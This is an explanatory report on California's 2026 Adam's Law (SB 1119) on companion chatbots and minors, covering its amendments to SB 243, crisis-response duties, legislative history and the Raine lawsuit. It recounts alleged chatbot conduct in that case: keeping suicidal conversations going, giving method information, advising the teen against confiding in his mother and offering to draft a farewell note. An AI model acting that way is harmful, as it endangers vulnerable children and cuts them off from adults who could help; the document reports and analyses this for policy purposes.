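# Adam's Law (SB 1119): California's 2026 law on companion chatbots and children

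## The 2025 chatbot law and what Adam's Law changes in it

A companion chatbot is a program that converses much as a person would, can serve as company, and can keep up a relationship across conversations. Companies market some of these programs as friends or romantic partners, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT can play the same role for a user who wants it to. Adam's Law (Senate Bill 1119) sets out the duties that companies offering companion chatbots in California will have to users under 18. It is named after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. He signed 13 bills on children and technology that day, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026); the most disputed of them restricts features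 such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16.

California already had a chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which Newsom had signed eleven months earlier. Steve Padilla, the San Diego Democrat who wrote that bill, also wrote Adam's Law, with Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. Adam's Law adds a chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code and removes part of the earlier law. Both laws place their duties on the "operator", the person or company that makes the chatbot available to a user in California.

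### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), protects users of any age. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not. The operator must also maintain a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details online. Without such a protocol, the chatbot may not engage with users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also warn, wherever users reach the chatbot, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

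Starting July 1, 2027, operators will report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Each report will give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The office will post the data. The statute limits the reports to those items and excludes personal information, so the public will learn how often chatbots referred people to a hotline but not how many of those people were children.

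Three further duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to an AI, even if no one would be misled. During a continuing interaction, it must show a notice at least every three hours that reminds the minor to take a break and repeats that the chatbot is an AI. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

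These protections are modest. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening may never see a break reminder, and the third duty doesn't cover written sexual role-play if the chatbot produces no images and doesn't tell the minor to do anything sexual.

### What Adam's Law deletes and what it keeps

For most of its life the bill left SB 243 alone. The version before the Assembly's privacy committee on July 1, 2026 would have added new duties to minors to the three already in SB 243. The committee staff's analysis, *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), quotes at length a letter from TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objecting to the overlap. An operator would have owed known minors a break reminder every three hours under one law and "periodic" AI notices under the other, with no indication whether meeting one standard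 satisfied the other. TechNet also complained that the legislature was adding to a law before it could judge the results. That complaint had some merit, since the first yearly reports were still a year away. Staff suggested that Padilla align the two laws.

The legislature did so by deleting part of SB 243. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows that by August 31, when the Assembly passed the bill, its title included an amendment to section 22602, the part of SB 243 that contains the three duties. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes all three and leaves the rest of SB 243 in place.

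| Duty under SB 243 | Under Adam's Law | What a child will get from July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice where a reasonable person would be misled (all users) | Kept | The same notice |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol (all users) | Kept | The same protocol, plus a crisis response protocol for children |
| Yearly reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Kept | First reports fall due |
| Warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | Kept | The same warning |
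| AI disclosure to known minors | Deleted | AI notice in a form suited to children, repeated during long sessions |
| Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Deleted | Usage reminders, with default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |
| Measures against sexually explicit content for known minors | Deleted | Measures against obscene matter, sexual abuse material and simulated romantic interest |

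The requirements in the new column are much stronger, and they are only part of the new chapter. A few, though, are less strict than they look. SB 243 sets an interval for the break reminder, while Adam's Law sets no timing for its usage reminders and says only that the AI notice must recur "periodically". That hardly matters while the one-hour limit is on, but a parent may lift the limit, and the operator would then have to decide how often to interrupt.

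Adam's Law also changes the legal definition used in the rule on sexual content. SB 243 uses a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct, whereas Adam's Law uses California's criminal definition of obscene matter, which requires, among other things, that the material, taken as a whole, lack serious value. An image can therefore be explicit without being obscene. But obscene matter includes writing as well as pictures, and the ban on simulated romance should cover much of the role-play that SB 243 misses.

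The deletion addressed only part of TechNet's complaint. The group had also objected to parallel self-harm protocols, and those remain. From July 2027, an operator with child users will need both the general protocol required by SB 243 and the more detailed one required by Adam's Law, although it can apparently write a single document that satisfies both.

### From knowing to finding out

All three deleted duties applied only when the operator knew that a user was a minor. SB 243 does not define that knowledge or require operators to ask users their age. An operator that never collected ages could plausibly claim that it knew of few or no minors, while one that asked took on duties that competitors avoided by not asking. The statute also does not say whether a child who types "I'm 14" into a chat has informed the company.

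Padilla had another bill pending in 2026 that would have kept this structure but tightened it. Its official digest, in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), described a trigger of "constructive knowledge", which in law usually means what a company ought to have known from the facts it had. The operative wording of the same January draft said "actual knowledge", so the drafters had not settled the point. The bill would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit material, where SB 243 requires only reasonable measures.

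Under Adam's Law, an operator's duties will no longer start with whether it knows a user is a child. The operator will have to either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine age, it relies first on the age signal, which is the age bracket that a phone's or computer's operating system passes to an app under California's Digital Age Assurance Act. If the signal doesn't settle the user's age, the operator must use the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. If everyone instead gets the children's protections, the default settings stay locked for each user unless the operator has actual knowledge that the user is not a child.

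In *Adam's Law*, a commentary for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) contrast this with many other states' chatbot laws, which protect minors only once the operator knows or has reason to know a user's age. Adam's Law also gives operators a commercial reason to learn users' ages, which SB 243 largely did not. An operator that chooses not to learn them will have to limit its adult customers to one-hour sessions and a chatbot that does not carry earlier conversations forward. Operators can also exclude children entirely, and those that do will owe little beyond the age check and a published description of how they carry it out.

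### The timetable

Most of this lies in the future. The chaptered text, meaning the final version filed with the Secretary of State, spreads the law's start over five years:

- January 1, 2027: the law takes effect. The three old duties to minors end. The duty to determine ages or protect everyone begins, as does the section on enforcement.
- July 1, 2027: the main duties begin. They include risk assessments before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot, a published child safety policy, the crisis response protocol, the default settings, the limits on what a chatbot may say to a child, and restrictions on advertising and on the use of children's data. Operators must also start preserving records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it.
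- January 1, 2028: the Attorney General must have a public channel open for complaints about companion chatbots. By the same date operators must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, a test they will repeat every two years.
- January 1, 2029: the first outside child safety audits are due for chatbots already on the market. A chatbot that an operator first releases after that date will need its audit before release.
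- January 1, 2032: the audit requirement reaches operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, which are exempt until then.

The act contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate bill on registering AI auditors, AB 1405, determines which one applies. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the second version appears to apply. The 2029 and 2032 dates are the same in both. Some summaries still include a yearly public report by the Attorney General from 2028, which was in the July draft but is not in the law.

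### Six months without the old duties or the new

The first two dates leave a gap of 181 days in which operators will owe minors neither the three original duties nor their replacements. Adam's Law removes the original duties from section 22602 without giving a starting date for that change, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the usual California rule. The sections containing the replacements each end with a sentence that delays them to July 1.

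The official digest at the head of the act confirms that the legislature meant to delete the old duties. Eichen and Leong also describe them as repealed and replaced, with the law taking effect in January and most new obligations in July. One provision that starts in January probably does not close this gap. It requires operators either to determine users' ages or to apply to all users "the protections afforded to children" by the sections that start in July. The more natural reading is that a section not yet operative affords no protections to apply. An aggressive reading would bring those protections forward by six months, but only for operators that do not check ages. An operator that had identified its child users would owe them nothing extra until July, and it is hard to believe anyone intended that.

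The order of events suggests an oversight. The July 2027 date was already in the bill when the privacy committee considered it. A late start did no harm then, because SB 243's duties would have remained in force. The deletion was added later, without the same delay. In *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release on the bill's passage, the bill's three authors presented Adam's Law as building on SB 243 and listed ten new requirements but no deletions.

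During those months, minors will still have the protections SB 243 gives all users: the suicide protocol with its crisis referrals, the notice for anyone who might take the chatbot for a human, the warning about suitability, and the right to sue over violations. Other laws from 2025 will also remain. A release from the California governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025), describes a ban on chatbots that pose as health care professionals, stronger civil remedies against those who knowingly help distribute deepfake pornography, and a rule that companies cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Both chatbot statutes also preserve claims under other law.

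The duties that lapse are narrower, but some of them matter. The general AI notice depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, and a nine-year-old may well be misled when that person would not. Losing the break reminder is a small loss. Losing the duty on sexually explicit content is serious, because neither chatbot statute will contain a replacement until July, and the deepfake law covers images of real people who did not consent, not what a chatbot shows or suggests to a child in conversation.

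The timing makes this worse because the three duties will end on January 1, the same day operators must begin determining users' ages. As Eichen and Leong explain, a developer that receives an age signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. If the duties had lasted until July, operators would for the first time have owed them to large numbers of users whose ages they could no longer claim not to know.

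The legislature seems unlikely to close the gap in time. SB 300, which would have kept the three duties, went to the Assembly's inactive file on August 30, 2026, the day before Adam's Law passed, and no later enactment appears to restore them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after the gap had ended, so only an urgency measure could help. Operators have already built the reminders and filters that SB 243 required and have little reason to remove them with stricter rules due in July, but section 22602 will no longer require them to keep those features running from January through June.

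## Adam Raine's death and the duties when a child is in danger

From July 2027, operators must do more for a child in danger than make the crisis referral that SB 243 already requires. Adam Raine's case, which prompted the new law, is a hard test of these duties because, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine, one of four children, was a high school student in Orange County. He read a lot, played basketball, practiced martial arts and hoped to study medicine. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died on April 11, 2025, at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against the company.

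Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives the family's account, which no court has tested. The Raines allege that ChatGPT went from being a homework aid to being their son's closest confidant, and that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with it. He first mentioned suicide to it in December 2024. Between March 22 and April 4, he told it about four suicide attempts and said nobody else knew. According to the Raines, the chatbot sometimes suggested that he get help but always kept the conversation going. They say it gave him information about methods, advised him against confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell note.

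The Raines' main claims are defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm until May 2024, then instructed it to stay in such conversations and let users feel heard. They allege that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They also allege that OpenAI cut planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from months to a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event.

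OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer of November 2025, the company said that Adam's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The figure of more than 100 referrals, to crisis services and to people he trusted, comes from the same filing. OpenAI also said in the filing that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him, as reported by Claims Journal (2025).

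OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* describes another defense, Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

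Both sides accept that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT and that it sometimes directed him to sources of help. They disagree about how to characterize the rest of its replies and whether those replies caused his death.

No court has ruled on the family's allegations. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with 12 others against OpenAI, over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objection, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The grouping lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but it does not determine fault. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to strict liability for defects,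 or a service, as OpenAI argues, and so exempt. After a hearing in July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. The law's authors present the family's allegation as fact when they say in their California State Senate press release that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

### What OpenAI changed

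The Raines asked for specific changes as well as damages. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they wanted mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the suit. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system determines that the teenager may be in acute distress. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

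One of the newer suits concerns conversations after those controls arrived. Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026 at 15, is among the parents in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). According to The San Francisco Focal, Habib alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT in late March about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Parental controls don't help a teenager whose parents haven't set them up, and Habib said the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

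### What the crisis response protocol must contain

According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the crisis response protocol is meant to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will produce statements promoting suicide or self-harm to a child.

The protocol must provide timely support within the service, with a clear referral to a hotline, text line or other suitable crisis service. The law does not specify what a child has to write before the referral appears, whereas under the June draft the operator had to determine that the child had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators will probably follow SB 243 and refer any child who expresses such thoughts.

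The protocol goes further if the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that the child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to a parent's;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the national crisis line, or to an equivalent service.

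Because the law says "at least one", an operator may offer the crisis line alone, even when it could alert a linked parent in seconds. A direct connection improves on a phone number in a chat window because the child has fewer steps to take, but the child still has to want to talk to someone.

This part of the protocol depends on the operator's determination. The law does not define "credible" or "imminent", require a person to review the conversation, or say who in the company decides. A dispute over violence against others, which the crisis protocol does not cover, suggests how that could go wrong. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI. According to Edelson PC, they allege that its safety staff had reviewed the shooter's account months earlier, found a credible and specific threat and urged the company to tell the police, but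 that its leaders overruled them. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges it did not alert the police but disputes the claims about its internal decisions. Under the protocol, if reviewers thought a child was in imminent danger and a manager disagreed, an operator could argue that it had never "determined" that a threat existed.

An operator may not satisfy the law by notifying a parent if the notice would risk a threat of serious harm to the child, as it could when a child describes violence at home. The operator will have to judge this risk from the conversation, perhaps within minutes. A parent's likely anger or a teenager's embarrassment would not normally be enough. When the exception applies, the operator must provide the crisis line because it is the only remaining option.

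An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child, though the law does not specify whether the child must be told first. Children with linked accounts must also receive a general warning that the operator may notify a parent if the chatbot detects possible risks to their safety or well-being. This warning covers much more than imminent suicide, so a child may reasonably expect more reporting than the law requires.

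The protocol does not require an operator to end a conversation or call emergency services, and the law does not include the automatic cutoff that the Raines asked for.

### After a death or serious self-harm

Section 21812.5 deals with harm that has already happened. If an operator knows that a child user has died or engaged in serious self-harm, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, unless it has already done so or notice is not practicable. This duty applies even without a linked account, and the operator cannot satisfy it by offering the crisis line instead.

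The section has no express exception for cases where the notice would endanger the child. That looks like an oversight, since this notice may be as dangerous as an earlier one for a teenager who self-harms because of abuse at home. An operator that wanted to withhold the notice would have to argue that a dangerous notice is not "practicable".

The law is also ambiguous about when the duty begins. The operator must know of the death or self-harm "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". If that phrase describes how the operator knows, it fits a child who tells the chatbot about an injury, but it makes little sense for a death, which the operator would learn about from someone else. If it describes why the child came to harm, it makes sense for a death but lets an operator avoid the duty by denying that the conversations were the cause. OpenAI denies causation in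 the Raine case. The press release from the bill's authors refers only to an operator being aware of self-harm, which suggests that they did not intend to make families prove causation before the duty applies.

The operator must also preserve any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. It must keep the record in a usable, exportable form for at least three years, and it may not delete the child's account during that time. The same duties apply when an operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat. They apparently do not apply when the operator offers only the crisis line and knows of no actual harm. An operator that never alerts parents will therefore have to keep fewer of these records, which could later be evidence against it.

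The Raines allege that they learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched Adam's devices after he died. Section 21812.5 would make it more likely that such conversations survive, but it does not require the operator to hand them over. Parents would still have to rely on whatever right they already have under California's privacy law to request a child's personal information. The preservation duty covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, so a defendant in a later lawsuit could argue that context is missing, as OpenAI has against the Raines. Families will be able to sue over violations of the crisis response protocol, but only public prosecutors will be able to enforce section 21812.5.

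### When an operator must tell a parent

The authors' press release wrongly says that the law requires notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, and many summaries make much the same mistake.

| Situation | What the operator will owe | Must it tell a parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Child expresses suicidal thoughts; operator finds no imminent threat | Referral to a crisis service | No |
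| Operator finds an imminent threat; account is linked | Notice to the parent, direct access to a crisis line, or both | No, if it provides the crisis line |
| Operator finds an imminent threat; account is not linked | Direct access to a crisis line | No |
| Operator finds an imminent threat; notice would risk serious harm to the child | Direct access to a crisis line | No |
| Operator knows of a death or serious self-harm | Notice to a parent and preservation of records | Yes, if practicable |

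The mistake probably comes from an earlier draft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the June version as requiring that a linked parent be notified by default within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, a term that includes financial harm and invasions of privacy as well as physical and psychological harm. The final law drops the 12-hour deadline, limits the trigger to imminent suicide or self-harm, and lets the operator provide the crisis line instead of notifying the parent.

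### The rules applied to the facts alleged

Suppose the law had been in force in the spring of 2025 and Adam's conversations went as his parents allege. He had no linked account, because OpenAI did not yet offer one.

Had SB 1119 been in force, Adam Raine's first mention of suicide, in December 2024, should have produced a referral. By March 2025 he was sending messages that stated an immediate intention to die, and it would have been hard for an operator to deny that these were a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI would then have had to connect him directly to a crisis line. It would not have had to warn his parents, because there was no linked account through which to reach them.

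By April, it would have been harder to tell whether the danger was imminent. According to the complaint, Adam had spoken of a date in August, so an operator looking only for immediate danger might have thought there was still time. He died almost four months before that date.

His reports of actual attempts would have mattered more. On the reading that best fits these facts, section 21812.5 would have required OpenAI to notify a parent after the first one, on March 22, nearly three weeks before his death. But the company could have objected that no employee knew what Adam had told the chatbot, and the law does not specify whether information in an operator's systems counts as the operator's knowledge. It could also have objected that it had no practicable way to reach his parents. Adam had a paid subscription, and billing details sometimes lead to a parent, but the law does not specify how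 hard an operator must look.

A referral alone would probably have changed nothing. By OpenAI's count, Adam received more than 100, but his parents say they were perfunctory and that the chatbot carried on regardless. A direct connection to a counselor might have been more useful, but it would still have depended on Adam's willingness to talk, and his parents say the chatbot had told him it was wise not to confide in his mother.

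Unlike a hotline number, a notice to his parents would not have relied on Adam to ask for help. The Raines say nobody but ChatGPT knew of the attempts. OpenAI says Adam described people ignoring his pleas for help. On either account, a plain message that he had tried to kill himself would have told his parents something they did not know or had not understood. It might not have saved him, but it would have had a much better chance than another hotline number.

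The law will also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to an appropriate adult. The alleged advice to Adam about his mother is a clear example of such discouragement. Information about suicide methods is less clearly covered, because a chatbot can supply it without encouraging anyone to use it. An operator would still be unwise to rely on that distinction, since the new protocol and the one in SB 243 are both meant to control suicide content.

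### How well chatbots recognize danger

These duties depend on the operator noticing that a child is in danger. Edelson PC, the Raines' law firm, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. On those figures, OpenAI would have had many chances to intervene even if it had acted only on the most confident flags.

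The same system allegedly scored the last photograph Adam sent at 0% for self-harm risk, although the photograph showed his preparations and followed months of conversation about suicide. A system that scores each message or image separately can miss a danger obvious from the history. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations but did not.

A chatbot's own responses also become less safe in long conversations. The complaint cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model passed every time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several exchanges. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". GPT-4o is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about the chatbots that children will use in July 2027, but it does show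 that single-question tests can badly overstate how safe a chatbot is. Ryan McBain, who led a study of chatbots at the research organization RAND, told Fortune (2025) that conversations that begin innocuously can develop in many directions.

The 377 flags show much less about false alarms, because they come from the chat history of one boy who died. Their usefulness as a warning also depends on how many teenagers produce similar flags because they are writing a story, studying a novel or worrying about a friend. Edelson PC cites documentation in which OpenAI reports that its software is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm content, but recognizing the subject of a message is much easier than deciding whether its author is in immediate danger.

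Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms, because imminent danger is rare. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 100 of them are in immediate danger. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or about 11 for every correct one. The numbers are invented, but any service with millions of young users will face some version of this problem.

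The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds. Offering a crisis line to a teenager who doesn't need one does little harm, but telling a parent that their child may be about to die, when the child was writing a short story, could do lasting damage. This is the best argument for letting operators offer the crisis line instead of telling a parent. The argument would be stronger if the law set a low threshold for the crisis line and a higher one for telling a parent. The law sets the same high threshold for both, although operators are free to offer the crisis line sooner.

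### Teenagers who stop confiding

Even an accurate alert has a drawback if teenagers expect it. The law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about risks to their safety. The warning is fair to the child, but a teenager who fears his parents' reaction may say nothing or move to an account they do not know about. The exception for serious harm will not help a teenager whose parents are merely strict, or one who has been talking to the chatbot about being gay but has not told his parents.

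An operator could reduce that risk by keeping the notice short. The law requires it only to notify the parent, not to send excerpts or explain what the child had been talking about. Telling the parent that the child may be in danger and should not be left alone would reveal far less than sending a transcript.

We don't know how many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot that might alert their parents, or how much they would lose by stopping. Their silence would be dangerous if the chatbot reliably sends suicidal children to people who can help, but if it behaves as the Raines allege, some children would be safer not confiding in it at all. OpenAI has been alerting parents since 2025 and could presumably measure whether teenagers write less about suicide after linking an account, and how often the alerts are mistaken. Its February 2026 update includes neither figure and reports only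 "encouraging engagement from families".

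## How the bill passed after an earlier one was vetoed

In September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died, California's legislature passed a blunter bill than the one that now carries his name. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was not "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it, and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, sponsored it. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the chatbot could not be foreseeably capable of:

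- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
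- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The word "capable" was the problem, because an operator could train a chatbot carefully, test it and filter its replies, and still foresee that it would occasionally say something on the list. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the only sure way to comply was to turn away everyone under 18. It gave the example of a reply about healthy eating that would help most teenagers but might reinforce an undisclosed eating disorder in another. It also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. The Santa example is a little contrived, but the general point was sound, because no company can promise that a general-purpose chatbot will never give a bad answer.

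Governor Newsom largely agreed. He vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the day SB 243 became law, and wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely and could not do so if the state kept them away from it. He called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work with the legislature on a 2026 bill that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely.

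AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot as one that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators could probably have offered minors a plainer assistant without those features, an option Newsom did not mention. Teenagers would have lost some useful functions, such as a tutor that remembers what they find difficult, but this would not have been a total ban. Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto (60 to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate), but they did not override Newsom's veto.

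### A second attempt, in two copies

Newsom told legislators in his veto message what he would sign, and they used that as their starting point. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis on LegiScan, SB 1119 and its Assembly twin, AB 2023, came out of meetings in both houses with interested groups after the veto. Both bills also drew on a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed and then halted.

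Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026, as a single sentence stating an intention to legislate on chatbots and children's safety. The working text followed on March 25. In the Assembly, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who had written the state's age-signal law, carried AB 2023. In April the two bills were nearly identical except for their remedies.

The new approach would let children keep using chatbots but require operators to limit the risks. The early drafts still had part of the problem that led to AB 1064's veto. They required "measures that prevent" a chatbot from doing the things on a new list, and a strict court might have treated any failure as a violation. The legislature did not soften this to "reasonable measures" until August.

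Industry groups still opposed the bill, but much more mildly. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, they wrote that they appreciated the bill's general approach of allowing young people access with different levels of protection, and they welcomed its use of the existing age signal. At that point, they mainly asked the legislature to wait and see how SB 243 worked.

Many legislators who had disliked AB 1064 also supported SB 1119. Six senators, all Republicans, had voted against AB 1064 in 2025. Five of them voted for SB 1119 when the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on May 19, and the sixth, Roger Niello, had already backed it in committee. The bill met slightly more resistance in the Assembly, where the judiciary committee passed it 10 to 1 in June, the privacy committee 12 to 2 in July and the appropriations committee 11 to 1 in August.

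AB 2023 passed the Assembly's privacy committee by 13 to 2 and had reached the Senate by mid-June, according to the Assembly's analyses on LegiScan. It seems to have stopped there, since the legislature needed only one of two nearly identical bills. The Senate's May analysis of SB 1119 named only Padilla as a lead author, but by the end of August Bauer-Kahan and Wicks, who had authored AB 2023, were listed with him. Wicks presented SB 1119 on the Assembly floor.

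### Who supported it and who opposed it

CalMatters (2026) lists about 20 organizations in support of the bill. They include Common Sense Media, Children Now, Encode AI, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the California Catholic Conference and the Los Angeles Unified School District. OpenAI is not on the list, though it also came to support the bill.

The list also does not match the figure of 250 organizations that has circulated as the size of the coalition behind the bill. That number may describe a wider campaign on children and technology, since a group can sign a joint letter without registering a position on a bill. The privacy committee's analysis on LegiScan mentions a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups, but that coalition formed to oppose the ballot measure. The open letter the analysis cites is dated March 18, a week before SB 1119 had a working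 text, so groups that signed it were not endorsing this bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce, usually called CalChamber, led the largest group of opponents, a coalition of trade associations. By July its complaints had become much more specific:

- Nobody could apply the definition of psychological harm, it argued, because children differ so much in maturity and resilience.
- The ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child did not separate harmful replies from ordinary, well-meant ones.
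- Each missed notice would count as a separate violation, and prosecutors could seek punitive damages without showing that anyone had been harmed.
- The privacy rules barred operators from using a child's personal information unless the bill expressly allowed it, yet the bill did not expressly allow any use.

The last complaint was right, because that draft as written would have stopped a chatbot from using a child's name or grade level to answer a question.

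TechNet, the technology trade group that had objected to the overlap with SB 243, also opposed the time limits, noting that they would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork as well as to a child talking to an artificial friend. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that large companies could absorb the cost of yearly assessments and audits but small ones could not. The state's society of certified public accountants wanted its members, who already work under professional rules, to be exempt from any new regulations for auditors.

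Some of the sharpest criticism came from groups that thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, and Parent Collective both opposed it through May. In a letter quoted in the Senate's floor analysis on LegiScan, the institute argued that no law could adequately protect children if it let companies manipulate their emotions to get them to return. It also objected that the bill covered psychological harm only when it was severe.

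By June both groups had moved to "support if amended". They asked for three enforcement terms from a bill in New York:

- Several defendants could each be liable for the whole of a child's losses.
- Companies could not use contracts to escape liability.
- If a child came to harm after a chatbot encouraged the harmful conduct, a court would presume that the chatbot had caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise.

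The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff were unenthusiastic, writing in their analysis on LegiScan that California limits shared liability to economic losses, that courts would probably refuse to enforce such contracts anyway, and that the presumption might seem to make the courts favor one side. None of the three proposals is in the law. The presumption was the most important, because causation is often the hardest thing for a family to prove. Under a rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to prove its claim that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death.

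Other supporters wanted changes too. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults as well, but suggested audits every two years instead of every year.

CalMatters lists the Children's Advocacy Institute and Oakland Privacy among the bill's supporters. It lists Parent Collective among the opponents, perhaps because of the position that group held in May.

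### From the March draft to the enacted law

The bill changed little between March and July. In April, Senate committees filled in the penalties, which the March draft had left blank, and let operators protect every user instead of checking ages. The June amendments mainly exempted colleges and employers that offer chatbots only to their own students or staff. Almost everything else changed in August.

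| Provision | March 25 draft | Draft at the July 1 hearing | Enacted law | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot | CalChamber's coalition, American Innovators Network |
| Outside audit | Every year, once the Attorney General had written rules | Same | Every two years, with the first due in 2029 | Oakland Privacy (two-year cycle); industry groups objected to the audits generally |
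| Audits of smaller companies | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt until 2032 if revenue is under $500 million | American Innovators Network, on behalf of startups |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 24 hours of signs of any covered harm | Within 12 hours of the same signs | "As soon as practicable", for imminent suicide or self-harm only, with a crisis line as an alternative | No request on record |
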